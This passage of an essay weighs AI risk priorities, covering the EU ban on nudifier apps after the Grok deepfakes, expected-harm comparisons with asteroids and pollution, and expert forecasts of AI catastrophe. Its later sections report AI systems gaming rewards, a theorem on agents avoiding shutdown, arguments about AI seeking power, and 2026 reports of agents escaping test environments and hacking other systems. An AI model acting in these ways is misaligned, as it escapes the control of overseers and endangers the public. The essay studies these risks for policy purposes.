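Other counts have the opposite problem, because they start from people but are vague about what happened to them. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, and concluded that this affected one in six women members. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that put their biography or portrait beside a link to an AI tool for undressing people. Some of the remaining results were old search entries for content that might never have existed. A page inviting strangers to undress a named politician is harmful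 in a different way from a published fake, but the one-in-six figure combines them.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

The Grok episode led to a change in the law within a year. Nudification apps, or nudifiers, which use AI to make a clothed person look naked, had existed since at least 2019. Köver (2026) writes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the first few images are free, users need only an email address to register, and almost any portrait on the internet will do. In May 2026 EU lawmakers and governments agreed to ban such systems, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) called "global outrage" over Grok. The ban became part of the Omnibus and has applied since 2 December 2026.

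EU law already dealt with some of this, but mostly after the fact. Shultz and colleagues object that it relied on victims finding and reporting the images. They also object that the strongest duties applied only to the largest platforms, while most of the images were on small sites, often run from outside the EU. The AI Act's disclosure rule for deepfakes does little to help a woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her, even if the image is labelled.

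The amended Article 5 bans selling, putting into service or using in the EU any AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), published by INHOPE, an association of hotlines that receive reports of such material, notes that AI can now produce it without starting from a photo of a real child.

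Read literally, a ban on systems that can make such images might outlaw most image generators. The European Parliament and Council therefore limited what providers are liable for. A provider breaks the law in two situations:

1. The system's purpose is to make the forbidden material.
2. The system has another purpose, but its design makes the forbidden material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

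A dedicated nudifier falls under the first rule unless it obtains the depicted person's real consent, which its provider must be able to collect reliably and demonstrate. A general chatbot such as Grok would fall under the second. Its provider can comply by, for example, removing sexual images from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. These measures must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If people find a way around them, the provider must respond. A user violates the ban only by using a system in order to make the material, so generating a nude by accident does not violate it.

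Cristianini had asked for this kind of specificity. The law names a danger and prohibits the product that causes it. Where the product has legitimate uses, the law gives the provider a specific duty. "Reasonable and adequate" is still vague, but the recitals list the measures lawmakers had in mind.

The ban is narrower than the harm that prompted it. It covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, and the recitals exclude partially nude images that show neither. Many of the requests to Grok were for bikinis. A bikini picture that a stranger makes of a woman without her consent can humiliate her, but the ban probably doesn't cover it, although other laws, such as those on privacy and data protection, still may. Because the estimates of 1.8 million or 3 million images may include such pictures, they can't be used as a baseline for how much harm the ban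 will prevent.

The EU's ban on AI nudifiers had little visible effect online on its first day. Mantzarlis and Shultz (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, checked the ten most-visited nudifier websites and could still reach nine from Germany and Italy. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) adds that the tenth, a site under Estonian law, appeared to have closed. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Mantzarlis and Shultz also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman or man who did not exist, to avoid undressing a real person. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

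That test shows how easy the sites are to use, but it doesn't prove that they broke the law, which protects identifiable people. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box or click through a warning to confirm that they have consent. That seems an unreliable way to get consent from the person in the photo, who never sees the box or the warning. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest that, to establish what the sites do with photos of real people, regulators need either full access to how the sites process images or a legal way to test them with photos donated by volunteers.

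The EU's ban on AI nudification apps has applied for only one day, so it is too soon to judge. Authorities in the member states and the Commission's AI Office can impose the same fines as for the Act's other banned practices, and victims can complain or go to court. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission has also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to stop their services spreading the apps. These requests may prove more useful than fines against small sites outside the EU, since those sites rely on large companies for hosting, search traffic and advertising.

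### From documented cases to expected harm

Lawmakers passed the ban without estimating the expected harm from nudifiers. They called the material sexual violence, noted that AI allowed abuse on a large scale, and treated that as enough to justify a ban. They didn't need an estimate to act on this one harm, but ranking it against other harms, as the expected-harm argument recommends, requires more data than anyone has.

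*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Like the OECD collection that the Commission used for its review, it can't show how often a system goes wrong. An increase in entries could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it or that journalists have become more interested in it. The entries range in scale from a single crash to a scheme that affected hundreds of thousands of people. The database also includes Robodebt, although it was simple automation.

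People are also more likely to report harms they notice. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself knows she has been harmed. If a biased program ranks a job applicant 40th, she usually gets the same rejection as the other rejected applicants and can't tell whether a fair program would have ranked her third. Dutch parents noticed the demands for money but couldn't see their risk scores. If such hidden harms are common, databases will underestimate them by an unknown amount.

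Even a complete count of harms would not show what would have happened without AI. Detroit police could have arrested the wrong man after an ordinary tip, and people made fake nudes with photo-editing software long before Grok. The expected harm from AI is the difference it makes. That difference is probably large for the Grok images, because people are unlikely to have made millions of them by hand in under two weeks. It is much less clear for the Dutch parents, because the same officials would have applied the same harsh rule to anyone they checked.

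Severity is even harder to measure. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to argue that multiplying probability by impact puts very different experiences on one scale, when there may be no agreed way to compare them. Regulators then rely on their own sense of what matters, which depends partly on who they are. Fry gives an example from food safety, where France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom scored risks differently under the same EU rules and reached different results. Food safety regulators have decades of research on bacteria and poisoning to use, but there is no comparable science for measuring discrimination and humiliation.

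Compensation is a poor unit for comparing the severity of these harms. Williams received $300,000 for an arrest and about 30 hours in custody. The Dutch government set a minimum payment of €30,000 for parents who had often spent years in debt, with more for those who could show greater losses. If these sums measured severity, a wrongful arrest would be up to ten times as bad as the ruin of a family's finances. The difference has more to do with American lawsuits and Dutch public budgets than with how much people suffered.

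A calculation with invented figures shows how widely estimates of the harm from the Grok images can vary. Suppose the images depict between 100,000 and 1 million people without their consent, and a reasonable person could value the harm to each at anywhere from €100 to €10,000. The total harm is then between €10 million and €10 billion, a thousandfold range. Two fairly careful estimates of the number of images differ by a factor of less than two, but better counts would barely narrow this range, because most of it comes from the number of people and the value placed on the harm to each.

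Supporters of the argument can reply that they don't need a precise total. These harms have happened repeatedly, so more are almost certain without changes to the systems or the rules, and even by the low estimates many people suffer real injuries. This is a good reason to regulate them. It shows that present harms are probable and that some are serious, but not how large they are compared with one another or with a much less likely harm to far more people.

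## Does defining risk as expected harm favour likely harms?

Cristianini inferred from the formula for expected harm, $R = \sum_i p_i s_i$, that the highest risks are harms that are both serious and probable (premise 3). That does not follow, because each harm contributes only the product of its probability $p_i$ and its severity $s_i$. A one in ten chance of killing 10 people and a one in a million chance of killing a million people both come to one expected death. If the rarer disaster would kill two million people, it is the larger risk, even though it will almost certainly never happen. So a regulator who accepts the definition still needs estimates of probability and severity before deciding to start with likely harms.

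### Asteroids and air pollution

Cristianini's example in The Conversation set an asteroid collision against pollution, and researchers have estimated the deaths from both.

The Health Effects Institute (2025), an American research organisation, estimates that air pollution contributed to 7.9 million deaths in 2023, about one in eight deaths worldwide. Outdoor fine particles accounted for 4.9 million of these, household smoke for 2.8 million and ozone for 470,000, with some overlap. Down To Earth's *Air pollution killing nine million a year as warming worsens air quality* (2025) describes a UN report of December 2025 that links nine million deaths a year to pollution.

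There seems to be no verified case of an asteroid killing anyone, so scientists can't estimate the risk by averaging past deaths. The US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) explains that for each size of asteroid, they instead multiply the deaths an impact would cause by how often such impacts happen, then add up the results. Scientific American's *Competing Catastrophes* gives the total as 91 expected deaths a year, a figure from the planetary scientist Alan Harris. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, NASA's previous estimate was about 150.

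On these figures air pollution is nearly 87,000 times as deadly as asteroids, so Cristianini was right about his example. But the asteroid figure is low partly because astronomers have searched for asteroids systematically. The National Research Council notes that before this search, most of the expected deaths came from impacts large enough to cause a global catastrophe. Such impacts are much rarer than small ones. An asteroid one kilometre across strikes about once in 700,000 years, compared with about once in 30,000 years for one 140 metres across. Ranking asteroid impacts by expected harm at that time would therefore have put the large, rare ones above the smaller, more likely ones.

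We can use figures from Newberry (2021), *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects*, to work out how much the search changed the expected death toll. Before the search, the estimated chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across would hit the Earth was about 1 in 5,000 per century. Such an impact might kill 1.9 billion people, a quarter of the population, which makes 380,000 expected deaths per century, or 3,800 a year. Astronomers have since tracked over 95% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre without finding one on course to hit us, and the estimated chance has fallen to about 1 in 120,000. The expected toll is now around 160 deaths a year, which is close to Harris's figure given how rough both are.

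This makes asteroids a poor stand-in for extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, and their estimates of the danger differ fairly little. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) found a yearly chance of about 9 in 100,000 that an asteroid larger than 140 metres will hit the Earth, roughly double two other recent estimates. Estimates for AI differ far more, and nobody can check them with similar observations.

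### The same arithmetic for AI

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 1% chance per century of killing all 8 billion people. The expected toll is 80 million deaths per century, or 800,000 a year. A harm that kills 8 million people a year, about as many as air pollution does, is ten times as large. The chance of extinction would have to be 10% per century for the two to be equal. These figures assume a population the size of today's and leave out everyone who would never be born.

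Air pollution is a demanding comparison, however, and an AI regulator doesn't have to make it. The table shows how the break-even probability falls when the competing harm is smaller.

| Deaths a year from the competing harm | Chance of extinction per century with the same expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 8 million (about the toll of air pollution) | 10% |
| 800,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 91 (Harris's figure for asteroids) | About 1 in 880,000 |

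Nobody has shown that AI causes close to 8 million deaths a year. The harms it has contributed to, such as debts, wrongful arrests and fake nudes, are mostly not deaths, and there is no agreed rate for converting them into deaths. If a regulator decided that all of AI's everyday harms together were as bad as 10,000 deaths a year (an invented figure), extinction would be the larger risk if its chance were above 1 in 8,000 per century.

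So the claim in premise 4 that extinction is "very improbable" isn't enough. Most people would describe a 1 in 1,000 chance per century that way, yet it amounts to 80,000 expected deaths a year. For the risk from AI to be as small as the current risk from asteroids, the chance of extinction would have to be around one in a million.

### Harm averted per euro

Premise 2 is that regulators should deal first with the dangers that carry the greatest expected harm, which is common advice. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 recommends ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood and dividing effort in proportion to expected harm. That is a sensible rule of thumb if all the risks are about equally easy to reduce. But some large risks are nearly impossible to reduce and some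 small ones are cheap to, so a regulator should ask how much harm the next euro would prevent.

Asteroids illustrate the difference, since their total risk is tiny but searching for them was good value by the usual standards of government. Newberry puts the cost of the search at about $600 million. He multiplies the 1 in 5,000 chance of an impact by 1.9 billion deaths and by a 1 in 20 chance that early warning would avert them. The result is 19,000 expected lives saved, at about $31,600 each. The 1 in 20 is a placeholder, because nobody has had to stop an asteroid, but the cost per life could be a hundred times higher and still be below the roughly $9 million at which American government programmes value a life. The search was not the cheapest way to save lives, as Newberry notes that the most effective charities do so for about $3,500 each.

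The next asteroid search would be less cost-effective. Newberry estimates that spending another $1.2 billion would save lives at about $75,000 each, assuming the work would remove nearly all the remaining risk. With the same 1 in 20 chance as before, it would cost about $1.5 million per life. Reducing the same kind of danger further would cost nearly fifty times as much per life because astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids.

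Their success also changed which asteroids deserve attention. Asa Palley and four co-authors used a decision tree to evaluate two new telescopes, according to the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business. They found that asteroids of 500 metres or more now pose a smaller combined threat than those of 140 metres or less, which are far more numerous and almost all untracked. They also found that the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile was worth its cost if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million, and that adding a space telescope was worthwhile above $3 million. Both thresholds are well below the $14.2 million per life that the US road safety agency uses.

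The same calculation can be done for AI, again with invented figures. Suppose a government spends €1 billion on AI safety and cuts the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. It saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at €12,500 each. If the programme is 100 times less effective, it cuts the chance by 1 in 10 million and saves 800 lives in expectation, at €1.25 million each. If spending the same money on cleaner cooking stoves would save 20,000 lives, at €50,000 each, then AI safety is the better choice in the optimistic case and a much worse one in the pessimistic case.

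The price per life is the same whether the total probability of extinction is 1% or 20%, as long as the programme reduces it by the same amount. The total does limit the possible reduction, because no programme can take 1 in 100,000 off a probability of one in a million. Within that limit, the result depends on the size of the reduction. Nobody can observe whether a programme has reduced the probability by 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, whereas health researchers can count the people who die of smoke.

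Someone who thinks extinction is by far the largest risk may therefore still have to start with mortgage software, if regulators know how to make that fairer but not how to make extinction less likely. But someone who thinks extinction is improbable may have to start with extinction if a cheap measure would help prevent it. Cristianini's complaint that the petitioners offered no remedies is thus a better argument for his order of priorities than his remark about probability, although it stops supporting that order once somebody proposes a remedy that works.

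### Counting future generations

All these figures count extinction as 8 billion deaths. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the remaining 1% could rebuild, and humanity might last another billion years.

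The philosopher Nick Bostrom quantified this in 2013. If the Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, there could be $10^{16}$ lives to come. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), likewise holds that the loss of humanity's future is what makes an existential catastrophe special, though he also appeals to what we owe the past generations who built our world.

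Newberry uses a lower figure of about $10^{14}$ future lives if humanity stays on Earth. With this figure, the invented €1 billion programme now saves a billion expected lives at €1 each, or at €100 each if it works 100 times less well, and it beats the stoves in both cases. The chance of extinction needed to equal a harm that kills 8 million people a year falls from 10% per century to 1 in 125,000. If people settle the solar system, Newberry's figure rises to $10^{27}$ lives, and each dollar spent on finding asteroids could be expected to save about 500 million lives, assuming at least a 1% chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid would wipe us out.

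Newberry's two figures for the future differ by a factor of ten trillion, so one uncertain number can outweigh everything else in the calculation. The calculation also counts a person never being born as a loss equal to a death. Many people reject this because someone who never exists cannot lose anything.

Shulman and Thornley, who want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophes, raise a more practical objection. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, they argue that the appeal to future generations "overshoots". If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for minuscule reductions in existential risk. Voters would remove that government, and Shulman and Thornley think the voters would have a moral case for doing so.

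Many people seem inclined to give future people some weight, but not full weight. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2019 study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber that asked the public about a version of Parfit's comparison. Only 23% judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people prompted to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Because the answers changed so much with the wording, they are a weak basis for setting a precise weight.

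### Cost-benefit analysis without the future

A government may be able to justify spending a lot on preventing catastrophes without counting the lives of future generations. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) that governments should apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to dangers such as asteroids and accidents in particle accelerators. Where nobody knows the probability, he suggested working backwards from current spending to the probability it implies. For example, if a government values each of 8 billion lives at €1 million and spends €80 million a year to eliminate a danger that would kill everyone, the spending makes sense if the danger has at least a 1 in 100 million chance of happening each year. People can then judge whether they believe the danger is that unlikely.

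Shulman and Thornley make the fullest recent version of the case. They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and they count only American lives. To put a price on those lives they use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 workers would each give up $1,000 in wages to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The calculation has four steps:

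1. The programme costs less than $400 billion and reduces the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. A global catastrophe here means one that kills at least 5 billion people.
2. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
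3. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit arrives only after ten years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the $400 billion cost even counting only Americans who are already alive. They would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, a benefit worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider all the assumptions behind this estimate cautious. If the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

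The weak point is the reduction in step 1. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine many worlds that fit the present evidence, and they judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They may well be right, but they have no data for this judgment. With their cautious values, the programme pays for itself only if the reduction is at least about 0.06 percentage points. With the more generous price and discount rate, that threshold falls to about 0.025.

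The result also applies less to AI than it seems to. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, at most $10 billion is for AI, and most of the rest is for defence against pandemics. They can justify much of the pandemic spending without forecasting an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so making a similar pandemic 0.2 percentage points less likely each year would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. There has been no AI disaster of that size on which to base a similar calculation. On the cautious values, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is no easier to verify than those in the invented example, although it seems easy to achieve to someone who accepts Ord's estimate of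 the risk from AI, which Shulman and Thornley use.

Testing catastrophes one at a time also has problems. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several potential catastrophes should not necessarily avert all of them, even if averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own, because the decisions affect one another. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge the related problem that preventive measures can make each other less useful. In their example, safer laboratories and better monitoring would each halve the risk of a pandemic, so whichever comes second removes only half as much risk as it would have alone.

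Economists infer the price of a life from small risks to separate people, and 5 billion deaths at once may be more than 5 billion times as bad as one. If the collapse of a society is an extra loss, the calculation understates the benefit of preventing it. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that when nobody can put narrow limits on how bad a catastrophe might be, the extreme outcomes can outweigh the effect of discounting "or anything else" in a cost-benefit analysis. The answer may then depend mostly on how the analyst treats the worst cases.

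Shulman and Thornley give future generations a small role in their argument. They say a government should count what citizens are willing to pay to protect those generations. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges where a few people could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild.

### Other definitions of risk

Premise 1 equates risk with expected harm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), Hansson traces this definition to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactor safety and says it is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. But experts have never unanimously accepted it. Aven (2010) lists several rival definitions, including the combination of an event's probability and its consequences, which is close to the AI Act's definition.

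Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object to defining risk as probability multiplied by damage. They define it as a set of triplets, $\{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$, in which $s_i$ is a scenario (not a severity, as above), $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ is the damage. From this set they draw a curve that shows the probability of damage beyond any given level. Expected harm is only the mean of the distribution that the curve describes, and they think a single number is too little to convey a risk.

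A harm that kills 800,000 people every year has the same expected deaths as a 1% chance per century of human extinction. Families grieve every year under the steady harm, but society carries on. The extinction risk has a 99% chance of killing nobody in a given century and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Expected deaths don't capture this difference. Nugent and colleagues warn against overlooking it even for asteroids, because global impacts are so much worse than local ones.

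Kaplan and Garrick also add a category, with its own probability, for scenarios nobody has thought of. Analysts should estimate that probability from whatever evidence they have, including the fact that no such scenario has happened yet. This partly answers Cristianini's demand for a description of how AI could cause extinction, because analysts can allow for the possibility without one. Regulators still can't write a rule against a scenario nobody has described.

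Hansson gives two cases in which ranking risks by expected deaths conflicts with reasonable moral views. In one, a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies is worse, by expected deaths, than a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. Yet a cautious person might prefer the risk to one person, to avoid a large disaster. Anyone who shares that preference should give extinction more weight than a ranking by expected deaths does.

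The other case is about fairness. Exposing one person to a 90% chance of death means 0.9 expected deaths, while exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance each means one. A regulator who minimises expected deaths must therefore choose to endanger the one person. Many people would rather spread the risk, and they would have a similar reason to worry about AI systems that repeatedly harm the same group, such as benefit claimants, even if the total harm is modest.

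It also matters who creates a risk and who agreed to it. Hansson suggests that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can give way when everyone gains from a fair exchange. Drivers, for instance, endanger one another, but each benefits from being allowed to drive. A bank that uses a biased credit score gets faster decisions, while the applicants it wrongly refuses get little or nothing. If an AI company took even a small chance of causing extinction, it would impose that chance on billions of people who had no say and might never use its products. The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed saw the same imbalance across AI risks generally, judging users and the public most vulnerable to them and developers, governments and other rule-makers most responsible for addressing them.

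## How likely is an AI catastrophe, and what if nobody can say?

Cristianini's argument depends on AI being very unlikely to cause extinction (premise 4), but he gave no figure. Other people have given many estimates, some for extinction and some for smaller catastrophes, ranging from almost zero to about one in four. Some researchers think policy should not use such estimates.

### What 272 experts expected by 2030

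In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues asked their 272 experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI whose decisions nobody can explain.

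For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. It also included harms that are hard to count, such as a total surveillance state or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. In the other, they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

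| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deceiving people, designing weapons or breaking into computers, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the AI's own goals. Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five still did, and none fell below 5%.

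These figures cover catastrophes that could fall far short of extinction. A million deaths is about one in every 8,000 people in the world. The financial threshold is lower. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that Shulman and Thornley used, $100 billion is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths. An expert who expected a series of cyberattacks costing more than $100 billion but killing nobody could therefore report a high chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not match one another. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion each year.

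So the study has little bearing on premise 4. It matters more for premise 3, that the largest risks are harms that are both serious and probable. If a harm on this scale has a one in five chance of happening within five years, it is probable by most people's standards, and it would rank near the top of a regulator's list under Cristianini's own rule.

The figures may well be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such people are probably more worried than other experts. The results are averages of personal judgments, so a few very high answers can raise them, and the experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. The figures also can't be added together, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

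The study is less useful for a regulator who also wants to know which measures work. The description of the second scenario was deliberately brief, so each expert may have imagined a different set of policies, and the fall from 21.5% to 12% can't be attributed to any one policy. The experts also didn't say how hard each risk would be to reduce.

A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, suggests lower odds. It questioned AI experts and other forecasters in May and June 2026. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability than that to a single category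 of risk, over a slightly shorter period and with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. Part of the gap may come from comparing averages with medians, and from the uncountable harms that only the Delphi study included. I would still treat the Delphi figures as the upper end of what experts believe.

### Forecasts of extinction

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity's survival, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

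A year later the research group AI Impacts polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It was the group's third such poll since 2016, according to *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a critical article in Scientific American. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more willing to reply.

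The institute's 2026 survey stopped short of extinction. It covered a disaster in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The lower row deserves more attention than it would have a few years ago because of how much AI research is already done by AI. Extinction would count as a disaster of this kind, so its probability can't exceed these figures but could be much lower.

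None of this makes extinction likely. But even the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is about thirty times the break-even chance of 1 in 8,000 from the earlier example, in which all of AI's everyday harms were as bad as 10,000 deaths a year. Premise 4 therefore holds only if the probability of extinction is far below that median. At least a quarter of the superforecasters did give estimates that low, close to zero.

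### Can anyone justify these numbers?

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* for AI as Normal Technology in 2024. They argue that if a government restricts people's freedom because of a probability, it must be able to explain where the probability came from. They see three ways to do this, and think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

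One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count how often similar events have happened. Insurers estimate a driver's risk this way, using the accидent records of comparable drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use any of these to predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

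Another way to estimate the probability is to calculate it from a well-supported theory. This works for asteroids because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones. But the future of AI depends on inventions, companies and governments, and nobody has a tested theory of those.

That leaves judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster had been right before. But a good record on ordinary events is almost no evidence of skill with very rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and the differences in score are tiny. With a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

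They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The estimates can also mislead the politicians who hear them. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%.

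A reader commenting on the essay raises another problem. Astronomers can estimate how dangerous an asteroid would be if nobody did anything about it. AI forecasters have no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. As a result, it is often unclear how much safety work a forecaster has assumed.

### Would AI seek power?

The best-known attempt to supply the missing theory is a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. He split the danger into six steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened:

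1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts with great skill (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build it (80%).
3. Making such AI pursue the goals people intend is much harder than making AI that only seems to (40%).
4. Some of the faulty systems seek power over people in very damaging ways (65%).
5. This continues until humanity as a whole has lost power (40%).
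6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

These multiply to about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The method makes disagreements easier to locate, but multiplying magnifies small differences. Someone who gave every step 90% would get 53%, compared with 1.6% for someone who gave every step 50%.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) disputes the usual grounds for steps 3 and 4. Those grounds begin with instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all want it. Thorstad, a philosopher, agrees that power is useful. Money would help him too, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Carlsmith's argument needs the stronger claim that many AI systems would want power so much that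 they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

One defence of that claim is that training often gives AI the wrong goals. Researchers rewarded one simple program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Thorstad answers that language models understand human aims far better than these programs did. He told GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

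This is rather weak evidence. A model's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can produce the answer people want to hear, but it may behave differently when it has a task and real tools. GPT-4o is also an old model. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Those incidents fell far short of disempowering humanity, but they are a reason not to rely on a model's description of itself.

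The other defence is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can shut down for good or move to any of four other states and stay there. Each of the five states carries a reward. If we shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, shutdown has the highest reward in only a fifth of the cases. An agent that maximises reward will therefore avoid shutdown in most cases, because staying on gives it more options.

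Thorstad has two good objections to drawing conclusions about real AI from this. The first is that developers don't choose an AI system's values by shuffling. Similarly, a man who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her doesn't have that preference by luck, even though some shufflings would rank robbery first. The second is that, by the same reasoning, we could easily remove the danger by adding a large number of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, from which the agent could never return. Under most shufflings, the agent would then choose to count sheep. If that seems absurd, then counting states is not a good guide to what an agent would do. Also, even an AI that avoids being switched off would not necessarily want to rule the world.

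Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments have not established the danger, and that policymakers need a stronger case to justify their level of concern. He doesn't estimate the danger or show that it is small. Companies may run millions of copies of a system, so even a rare failure could be disastrous. He also leaves aside people who use AI to do harm on purpose, one of the Delphi panel's main worries.

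### A low estimate needs reasons too

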